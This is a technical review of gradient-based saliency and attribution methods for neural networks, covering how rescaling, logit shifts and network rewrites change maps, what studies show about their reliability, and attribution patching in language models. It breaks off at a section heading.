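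Kim then ran 66 tests on individual layers of text classifiers. Rescaling the weights changed no predictions, but in the median test only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. The largest effect on accuracy came from removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads of a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The original and rescaled weights gave lists that differed in four heads. The pruned model was right 50.92 per cent of the time with the list from the original weights, which is close to guessing, and 94.84 per cent with the list from the rescaled weights.

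These rescalings were deliberate, but some model compression methods rescale weights in the same way before anyone computes a gradient. The public models that Kim examined were only slightly unbalanced; factors between 0.837 and 1.077 made the paired matrices equal in size. But even the mildest setting in the pruning experiments produced an accuracy gap of almost 18 percentage points on one task.

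Three measurements selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests:

- The size of the weights multiplied by the size of their gradient. For the ReLU unit's incoming weight, this is 3 × 2 = 6 before rescaling and 30 × 0.2 = 6 after it.
- The ordinary gradient, computed after rescaling each pair of matrices to equal size.
- The change in the logits when the head is removed, which takes an extra run of the network for each head.

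The first two deal only with rescaling, and can still change if the hidden values are mixed together, as Q mixes them in a linear network. Kim derives another score that stays the same under any such mixing, but it measures the importance of a whole matrix product and can't rank the product's components. Pruning by the balanced gradients sometimes damaged the model, so a consistent choice may still be a bad one. These fixes aren't needed for gradients with respect to the input.

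### The same probabilities from different logits

Users of a classifier usually see its probabilities or its chosen class, but many saliency maps explain a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the probabilities do not determine the logits. Softmax gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

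Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∂g/∂x, which can be any vector we choose at a given input.

Suppose a classifier with one input has the logits 2x and x, and we subtract 3x from both.

| | Original | After subtracting 3x |
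|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2x and x | −x and −2x |
| Gradient of the first logit | 2 | −1 |
| Probability of class 1 at x = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of its log-probability at x = 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gradient of the logit difference | 1 | 1 |

Raising x makes class 1 more probable by the same amount in both models. In the altered model, the first logit falls as x rises, but the second falls faster. If we looked only at the gradient of the first logit, we would conclude that raising x favours class 1 in the original model but counts against it in the altered one.

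The gradient of a log-probability is safe because it compares the classes:

∂(log pᵢ)/∂x = ∂fᵢ/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂fₖ/∂x

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the input gradient of a class's log-probability. That gradient is the gradient of the class's logit minus the probability-weighted sum of all the logit gradients, and g adds ∂g/∂x to both terms because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't change either, nor does the input gradient of the usual training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class.

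For a confident prediction, the logit difference is more useful than the log-probability. In the example, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p₁, which falls to 0.007 at x = 5, while the gradient of the logit difference is still 1. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily swamp the tiny gradients of a confident model's loss. But to use a logit difference, we have to choose a class to compare with.

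Adding the same list of numbers to every class's output weights in a real network produces such a shift, because it adds the same function to every logit. Ordinary training restricts these shifts, though. A shared shift doesn't change the training loss, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' output weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls that sum towards zero. If the sum reaches zero, the average of the logits no longer depends on the input, and each logit's gradient is already a comparison with the average class. The logit gradients of a normally trained model may therefore be less arbitrary than the theorem allows, but we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether they are.

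The shift also affects class activation maps. HiResCAM resembles Grad-CAM but multiplies each position in a feature map by the derivative at that position instead of by the map's average derivative. If the output layer is linear and has no bias, the scores in a class's map add up to its logit. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, show that adding the same pattern to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever the pattern is. The maps could therefore highlight any region. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the shared pattern, and the differences determine the probabilities exactly. A classifier with two classes and a single logit doesn't have this problem, because that logit is already a comparison between the two.

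*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier by comparing Grad-CAM maps before and after an alteration that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The maps computed from logits changed and tended to look the same for every class, while those computed from probabilities did not change. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also favours starting the backward pass from the softmax output, because the explanation is then more closely tied to the prediction. Some methods need small changes for this to work, such as removing a ReLU that would discard the evidence against a class. People can also alter a model to make its explanations misleading without changing its predictions.

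### The same decisions, or nearly the same outputs

Comparing logits doesn't help if two models share only their decisions. Suppose two binary classifiers choose class 1 whenever x is positive, and the class 1 logit minus the other logit is x in the first model and x/(1 + x²) in the second. At x = 2, the gradients of these differences are 1 and −0.12. Both gradients are correct, because raising x from 2 makes the first model more confident in class 1 and the second less confident.

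Two models can also have nearly identical outputs but very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to a model's loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by as much as 10. A wave this rapid is an extreme case, but it shows why a test set can't establish that two models have the same gradients. The gradient at a test image depends on the outputs at inputs very close to that image as well as on the output for the image itself.

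### Why logit gradients look structured

If logit gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that they so often pick out the object in a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what the images in each class look like. We can read its logits as a joint probability density for images and classes:

p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Working out the probability of each class from this density gives back the softmax formula. The density of images within class i is p(x, i) divided by the overall probability of the class, which doesn't depend on x. Therefore

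∂(log p(x | i))/∂x = ∂fᵢ/∂x

On this reading, a logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, which isn't the same as making the class more probable. For example, sharper fur might make a picture more typical of both cats and dogs. Both logits would then have large gradients at the fur, even if the fur didn't help the model tell cats from dogs.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients look structured when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used score matching, which trains the gradient of the log-density to fit that of the data, an opposite procedure they devised to make the fit worse, and a penalty on large gradients. To judge each density, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise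 a class's logit, and recorded how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradient maps were clearest for the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest for the one trained to fit the density badly. The first two also kept the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients.

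These results make it plausible that the implicit density affects how structured a map looks, but they don't show that it explains the maps of ordinary networks. The gradient penalty, which doesn't fit a density directly, worked at least as well as score matching in generating images, so smoothness may be what matters. The ordinary network's implicit density also matched the data poorly, since it was higher for noisy images than for real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a good match, and suggest that such training may implicitly penalise large gradients.

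The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. This counts against the pixel test, which seems partly to measure how well gradients identify the pixels that matter in photographs generally. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers, which is sensible when a logit difference is just as easy to compute.

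### Methods that depend on how the network is written

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. Training might produce either network depending on its starting weights, and they argue that this shouldn't affect the explanation. The plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients all have this property. Models that differ by the softmax shift are equivalent as functions that return probabilities but not as functions that return logits, so the requirement applies to them only when we explain the probabilities.

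Guided backpropagation lacks this property, as a very small network can show. We can write f(x) = x as

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

At x = −1, the first unit is off and passes nothing back. The second unit is on, but its output weight is −1, so it receives a backward value of −1, which guided backpropagation discards because it is negative. The method therefore returns 0, although the gradient is 1. If a single linear unit computes x instead, there is no ReLU, and guided backpropagation returns 1.

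Guided backpropagation fails in this way when two networks divide the same calculation among their units differently. Rescaling a ReLU unit isn't enough to cause the failure, because the backward value is divided by c, which keeps its sign, and the incoming weight then multiplies it by c again.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, list DeconvNet, LRP and DeepLIFT as other methods that lack the property. Their 2017 paper gives a pair of equivalent networks:

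f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The sums entering the last ReLU in f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. At the input (3, 1), both outputs are 1 and both input gradients are (1, −1). With (0, 0) as the reference, IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In f, the sum entering the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions. In g, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions unchanged. The chain rule makes such internal differences cancel for the derivatives that IG uses, but not for the finite differences that DeepLIFT uses.

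The z+ rule, the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions, can even give most of the score to an input that the function ignores. Take f = x₁, and add two terms that cancel:

f = x₁ + ReLU(10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂)

At (1, 1), the contributions to the output are 1, 10 and −10. The z+ rule drops the −10 and divides the score of 1 in proportion to the other two, so x₁ gets 0.09 and x₂ gets 0.91. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) rewrites VGG-19, an image classifier, in much the same way without changing its function. In a setting where some regions of the image have no connection to the chosen output, the rewrite moved nearly all of the z+ rule's attribution to those regions.

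Someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output might want a method that distinguishes between implementations. But a map of pixel scores can't describe that computation, and people will read a high score for x₂ as a sign that the output depends on x₂.

### The same pictures with different numbers

Even an implementation-invariant method can give different maps for two models that treat every picture identically. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The second network had the same weights, and only its first-layer biases changed. If m is the shift added to the input, a unit with weights w and bias b gets the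 new bias

b − w·m

This exactly cancels the shift, so every hidden value is the same. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent and gave the same output for every digit.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but Gradient × Input did not. For example, suppose the first network computes f = 2x₁ + x₂ from two pixels, the first white and the second black. With the original values, (1, 0), Gradient × Input gives (2, 0). With the shifted values, (0, −1), the second network computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 3, which is still 2, but Gradient × Input gives (0, −1), so the only nonzero score is now on the black pixel and is negative.

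The IG maps also changed when the baseline was zero, because zero represents a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. With a black baseline in both encodings, the maps were identical. Kindermans and colleagues then used a pattern of checkered boxes as the shift, again with biases that cancelled it. The boxes appeared in the IG maps with both baselines they tried, since neither baseline included the pattern.

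They conclude that methods like these can be unreliable, and propose that a saliency method should respond to a transformation of the input only if the model does. For IG, the problem comes from the choice of baseline. If we add the boxes to the baseline as well as to the image, the path between them passes through the same pictures as before, and the scores don't change. Gradient × Input has no baseline to adjust, so its meaning depends on which colour the programmer chose to store as zero.

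## Does a map that depends on the weights describe what the model does?

Dependence on the weights isn't enough for a map to describe a model, but it is necessary. Two sets of weights can make a network behave differently, and if a method gives the same map for both, anyone who uses the map to answer a question about that behaviour will be wrong about one of the networks. Guided backpropagation fails in this way for questions about why the last layers preferred one class to another.

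A map can depend on the weights without describing what the model does. The program mentioned earlier, which uses the weights as the seed for a picture of noise, would score very well on any randomisation test, whether or not the maps keep their signs. Requiring equivalent networks to get the same map wouldn't rule out such a program either. It could instead use the network's rounded outputs for a thousand fixed photographs as the seed, so that the picture changed only when the function did. The picture still wouldn't help anyone predict how the network responds to a change in the input.

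### What the gradient predicts

The input gradient does make such a prediction. If we change the input by a small amount d, then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ dᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a ReLU network, the gradient's prediction is exact until the change in input switches a unit on or off. The earlier network with f = 2h₁ + h₂ has output 13 and gradient (5, 3) at the input (2, 1). If we raise x₂ from 1 to 5, the gradient predicts 13 + 4 × 3 = 25, which is correct. If we raise it to 8, the prediction is 34 but the output is 36, because h₂ turned off when x₂ reached 6. Large networks have so many units that even a small change can switch some of them, and the errors can add up.

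The best-known failure is saturation. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. The gradient is accurate for small changes, since moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 would not change the output. It is misleading only if we take it to mean that the output doesn't depend on x.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss the output's dependence on the features. For example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 at the input (1, 1). Setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is enough to keep it there, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

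| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output when this feature alone is set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

Setting both features to 0 lowers the output by 1, and Integrated Gradients (IG) attributes half of this drop to each feature. All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

### Two models with the same attributions

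IG avoids this kind of saturation because it is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows that completeness has a drawback. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

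A feature can get the same score in two models even when increasing it raises one model's output and lowers the other's. For example, suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = x(3 − x), with an input of x = 2 and a baseline of 0. Both functions equal 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must give x a score of 2 in both cases. But increasing x to 3 raises f to 3 and lowers g to 0. Adding functions of other features to both models doesn't change this, because linearity leaves the score for x at 2.

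Suppose a rule for reading the scores gives the answer "the output will rise" with probability p for the scores that the two models share. The rule is then right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, which is no better than guessing with a biased coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any sufficiently flexible class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Like the argument against guided backpropagation, this one relies on two models that behave differently but have the same map.

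The theorem applies to several questions people use attributions to answer:

- Would the output rise or fall if a feature changed by a given amount? A rejected loan applicant might ask this to find out what to change.
- Does the model ignore a feature that it ought to ignore? The function x(2 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so a complete method gives x a score of 0, as it would for a model that ignored x. But the output is 1 at x = 1.

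These are worst cases, and a trained network might behave more simply between the baseline and the input. The theorem proves only that complete and linear methods do no better than guessing on some networks.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. By definition, the gradient gives the right answer for infinitely small changes to the input, but it has a similar weakness for larger ones. For example, the functions x(3 − x) and 4 − x both have the value 2 and the slope −1 at x = 2, but at x = 0 the first equals 0 and the second equals 4.

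Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether changing a feature within some range can lower the output, we can run the model on many random values in that range. If 1 per cent of the range lowers the output, 300 random queries will miss it only about 5 per cent of the time. Running the model hundreds of times takes much more computation than one backward pass, but it lets us answer questions that we can't answer from a complete and linear map.

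A fair defense of IG is that it was designed to divide up a difference in output, not to predict what happens elsewhere. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such methods can disagree even when all of them are calculated correctly. This justifies the mathematics of IG, but not the common practice of reading a high score as a prediction about what would change the output.

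### Do large gradients mark the features a network uses?

People often assume that pixels with larger gradients in a saliency map matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a variant of ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the network. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two datasets, one with only the top k per cent of pixels in every image and the other with only the bottom k per cent. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking would give a difference of zero on average.

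The result depended on the network and the data. For small fully connected networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST it was no better than for a random ranking at most values of k. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40 per cent, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

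A new network can learn from pixels that the original network didn't use. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and of a fully connected network highlighted both blocks.

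When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. In the original effect, which they call feature leakage, the gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images.

A simplified version of the dataset shows how this happens. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are 0. A network can classify these inputs perfectly with

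f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Training tends towards a classifier with the largest margin, and they show that one such classifier has a gradient of the same size at every position where a signal can appear and zero elsewhere. In practice, a network with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to all five positions.

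This gradient correctly describes the network, because the output would change if a signal appeared at any of the five positions. But it doesn't identify which number produced this prediction. Gradient × Input identifies it here, because the other four numbers are 0. This method might not help with BlockMNIST, where the square isn't black.

The gradients improved greatly when Shah and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. On BlockMNIST, the gradients highlighted only the digit. On the photographs, the difference in accuracy became positive, and it grew with larger alterations in training.

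The simplified dataset suggests a reason. Suppose an adversary can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit used in one of the experiments. If the signal is 1, the adversary can reduce it to 0.65 and set the other four numbers to −0.35, so the sum becomes −0.75 and the network chooses the wrong class. A network can resist this by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35:

f = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)]

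where i runs from 1 to 5. The same attack now leaves an output of 0.30, which still has the right sign. At the original input, the gradient is 1 for the signal and 0 for everything else. So leakage is partly a property of how the network was trained, and changing the training can make its gradients much easier to interpret.

### Planted bugs and misleading cues

If maps describe what a model does, they should help people find faults in it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) by planting faults. In one test, they placed every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds well enough to tell sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without an animal.

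The maps reflected this. For 15 methods, the researchers compared each picture's map with one that credited only the background, weighted by the method's own map of the background alone. The average SSIM ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across methods. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82, close to the plain gradient's 0.83, even though it barely depends on the last layers, so a method can do well on this test without depending much on them.

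The maps did not help to find mislabelled training images. The researchers compared each mislabelled image's map with its map from a network trained on the correct label, and the SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99. For the plain gradient, they took absolute values, which would hide a change from evidence for "dog" to evidence for "bird".

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. Participants saw the images, the predictions, and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or IG. The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 respectively for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the background model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because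 the predictions were wrong. Most people can recognise a mistaken prediction about a dog, so the maps might matter more to people judging an unfamiliar task.

The background test had no control, so it did not show how the maps of a normal network would have scored. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added one in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each training set a cue unrelated to it: a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

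The table shows the SSIM between each method's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the normal networks' maps scored nearly as high as those of the networks that relied on the tag, and for the plain gradient they scored higher. The maps would therefore look successful only if we left out the normal networks. SSIM itself may account for part of the similarity, since a map of a small tag is mostly blank and blank areas raise the score. The gap between the two kinds of network is therefore more informative than either score, and it was clear only for the hand X-rays.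 When the cue was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag might look only at images without one. On such images, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG maps of the two kinds of network had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42, so they differed, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't there. This is a harsh test, because in practice the engineer could also look through the training images, some of which contain the tag.

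The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Without a warning about possible cues, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. Both groups gave the normal model a 4. The maps made people slightly more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it, and a warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad group's rating further.

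*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports more encouraging results from a similar design with a planted background cue. Of the methods it tested, a gradient-based variant called SG-IG-SQ was the most promising for revealing the problem. However, the cue was known in advance. Adebayo and colleagues also recommend using maps under that condition, computing them for images that contain the suspected cue and for the class it is tied to. Someone who already suspects a cue can also add it to other images and see whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their networks.

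### Networks trained alike

Two networks can have very different maps even without a planted fault. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on the same photographs from ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices during training. All were between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accurate.

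For each image, the researchers calculated the average map and the variation around it. They divided the size of the first by the size of the second to get a signal-to-noise ratio, r. For maps from two independently trained networks, the cosine similarity should be roughly

r² / (1 + r²)

because the two maps share only the average. The table applies this formula to the published ratios.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate cosine similarity |
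|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| IG | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

For some images, the maps differed enough to highlight different parts of the image. Gradients were more consistent in wider networks and less consistent in deeper ones. In a separate comparison, starting every copy from the same weights raised the ratio for the gradient only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random choices during training also mattered.

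Averaging the maps of n networks reduces the variation by a factor of √n. With 30 networks, the gradient's ratio rises from 0.59 to about 3.2, and the averages from two separate groups of 30 should have a cosine similarity of about 0.91.

Whether this variation is noise depends on what we want to explain. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient, so different gradients mean that the networks respond differently near the image. Suppose two features always have the same value in the training data. One network might learn f = x₁ and another f = x₂. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is correct for its own network. The average, (½, ½), describes neither network, although it is the exact gradient of their average output. Averaging therefore helps someone who wants to know which features predict the class, or who uses the networks as a group. It would hide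 the difference from someone checking one network before using it.

Woerl and colleagues similarly say that saliency methods tend to capture information about the model rather than the phenomenon it models, though they say their results don't show any of the methods to be bad. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a related warning about suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. For example, suppose x₁ is the target plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts the target perfectly and has the gradient (1, −1). The map correctly shows that the model uses x₂, but if the target were a disease, a doctor would be wrong to take x₂ for a symptom of it.

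In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in a medical setting. They trained 90 networks on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), using ten random starts for each of nine diagnoses. All the networks performed well, but for most of the 12 attribution methods, maps from different starts had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65.

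SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, at 0.82, but it was also one of three whose maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after the researchers randomised the whole network. Some of its consistency may therefore come from the shape of the recording rather than from anything the networks learned, since a method that copied the recording would be perfectly consistent. Grad-CAM, the most stable method on photographs, varied the most from case to case here, so its stability may not carry over to other kinds of data.

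### Recent comparisons with direct tests

Newer methods increasingly query the model instead of differentiating it. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods which search for the best regions to reveal score highest on insertion and deletion tests. High scores are expected, because the search uses the model's response to partly hidden images, which the tests also measure. The search also takes a lot of computation. A simple version that ranks 64 regions by trying every remaining one at each step needs 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model.

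Measuring a model's response directly doesn't remove the need to keep its sign. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compares a model's scores for two versions of an image, such as the same object on two backgrounds, while gradually revealing both. It separates the score differences along the way into three components: those that agree with the final difference, those that oppose it, and those that appear even though the final difference is negligible. A test on 72 image classifiers compared cases in which the total response was almost the same size but the models behaved differently. The largest component matched the observed behaviour in 96.4 per cent of cases, whereas the size of the response alone matched it in 35.0 per cent, about as often as guessing among three equally common behaviours.

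Gradient methods remain competitive in some settings. In one experiment on a very large image model, the new method only matched a strong gradient-based method, although it took less than a quarter of the time.

### Questions a gradient map can answer

The plain signed gradient is well suited to predicting how an output would respond to small changes in the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one backward pass replaces more than 150,000 separate runs, each changing a single input value. We can check the prediction by making a small change along the gradient and comparing the actual change in output with the predicted one.

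Integrated gradients (IG) is suitable for dividing a difference in output among the input features, as long as we state the baseline and treat the division as one reasonable convention among several. A map can help support the claim that a network uses a particular visual cue if the same method gives a clearly different map for a network known to ignore that cue.

There is much weaker evidence that a map can predict the effect of a large change, show that a network ignores a feature, or reveal a fault that nobody suspects. Changing the feature and running the model is a better way to measure a large change's effect or check whether the network ignores the feature. A map may suggest a possible fault to test for, but an ordinary-looking map is not evidence that the model is sound. To learn which features matter in the world, we need at least several independently trained networks, and even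 a pattern they all share could come from a suppressor variable.

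## Do the same problems arise in language models?

Some of the same problems arise in language models. Flat regions and cancelling signs also affect their gradient scores, but researchers can check many of these scores against a direct measurement. Using random-weight baselines, researchers have also found a separate problem with the scores they use to judge features learned from a model's activations.

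### From words to components

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Researchers usually add up the scores of all the numbers in an embedding to get one score per token, as in the earlier film-review experiments.

A word can't change by a small amount. Slightly changing the embedding of "good" produces a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing "good" with "bad" is a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly.

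Researchers also use gradients to score components inside the model, such as attention heads and neurons. Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. For example, a good model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". We run the model on this prompt and on a second prompt with the names swapped, then run it on the first again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. The component's effect is the resulting change in some measure L, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

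Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the estimate is

Σᵢ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂L/∂aᵢ

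with the gradient taken on the first prompt. Apart from its sign, this is Gradient × Input with the second prompt as the baseline. As in Grad-CAM, the weights of later layers enter through the gradient and those of earlier layers through the activations.

Suppose two heads in a layer each have a single number as their activation.

| | Change in activation | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
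| Head A | −2 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Head B | −1.5 | −2 | +3 |

The signed effects add up to 0 and their absolute values to 6. If the model is roughly linear here, the signed sum correctly predicts that replacing both heads at once would change nothing. But someone using it to decide whether to examine the layer more closely would miss two heads that each shift the output by 3. Effects can also cancel across prompts, when a head raises L on one and lowers it on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging.

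### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention: an attention head computes its weights with a softmax, which is almost flat when one token gets nearly all the weight. With two tokens, if the first token's score exceeds the second's by s, the first token's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s is 6 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient gives an estimated change of only −0.02. This error can be fixed by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

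The other reason is cancellation between paths. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. An error of 10 per cent that changes the indirect effect to −9.9 reduces the estimated total to 0.1. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 10, which raises the average. The average helps identify the component, but it has no sign and no longer predicts the total effect.

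This is acceptable because they use the scores only to decide which components to measure first. Measuring a component soon corrects a score that is too high, but a component that scores too low may never be measured. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, even plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other methods they tried. The layer-blocking step helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts.

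*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) borrows a remedy for flat regions from Integrated Gradients (IG). It scores the connections between components, and replaces the single gradient with an average over blends of the two prompts' embeddings. For a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes it, the score is

(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a

where z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts and k runs from 0 to m − 1. The average also makes it possible to use a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from normal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero on the original prompt and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero for every component, whatever the weights are. On a blended prompt it generally isn't.

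Blending the prompts changes the whole network at once, whereas activation patching changes one component, so the two can disagree however many blends we use. If we blended only the component's own activation, completeness would make the result equal to the measured effect, but every component would need its own series of runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all these variants also need a second prompt that lines up with the first.

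### How large the errors are

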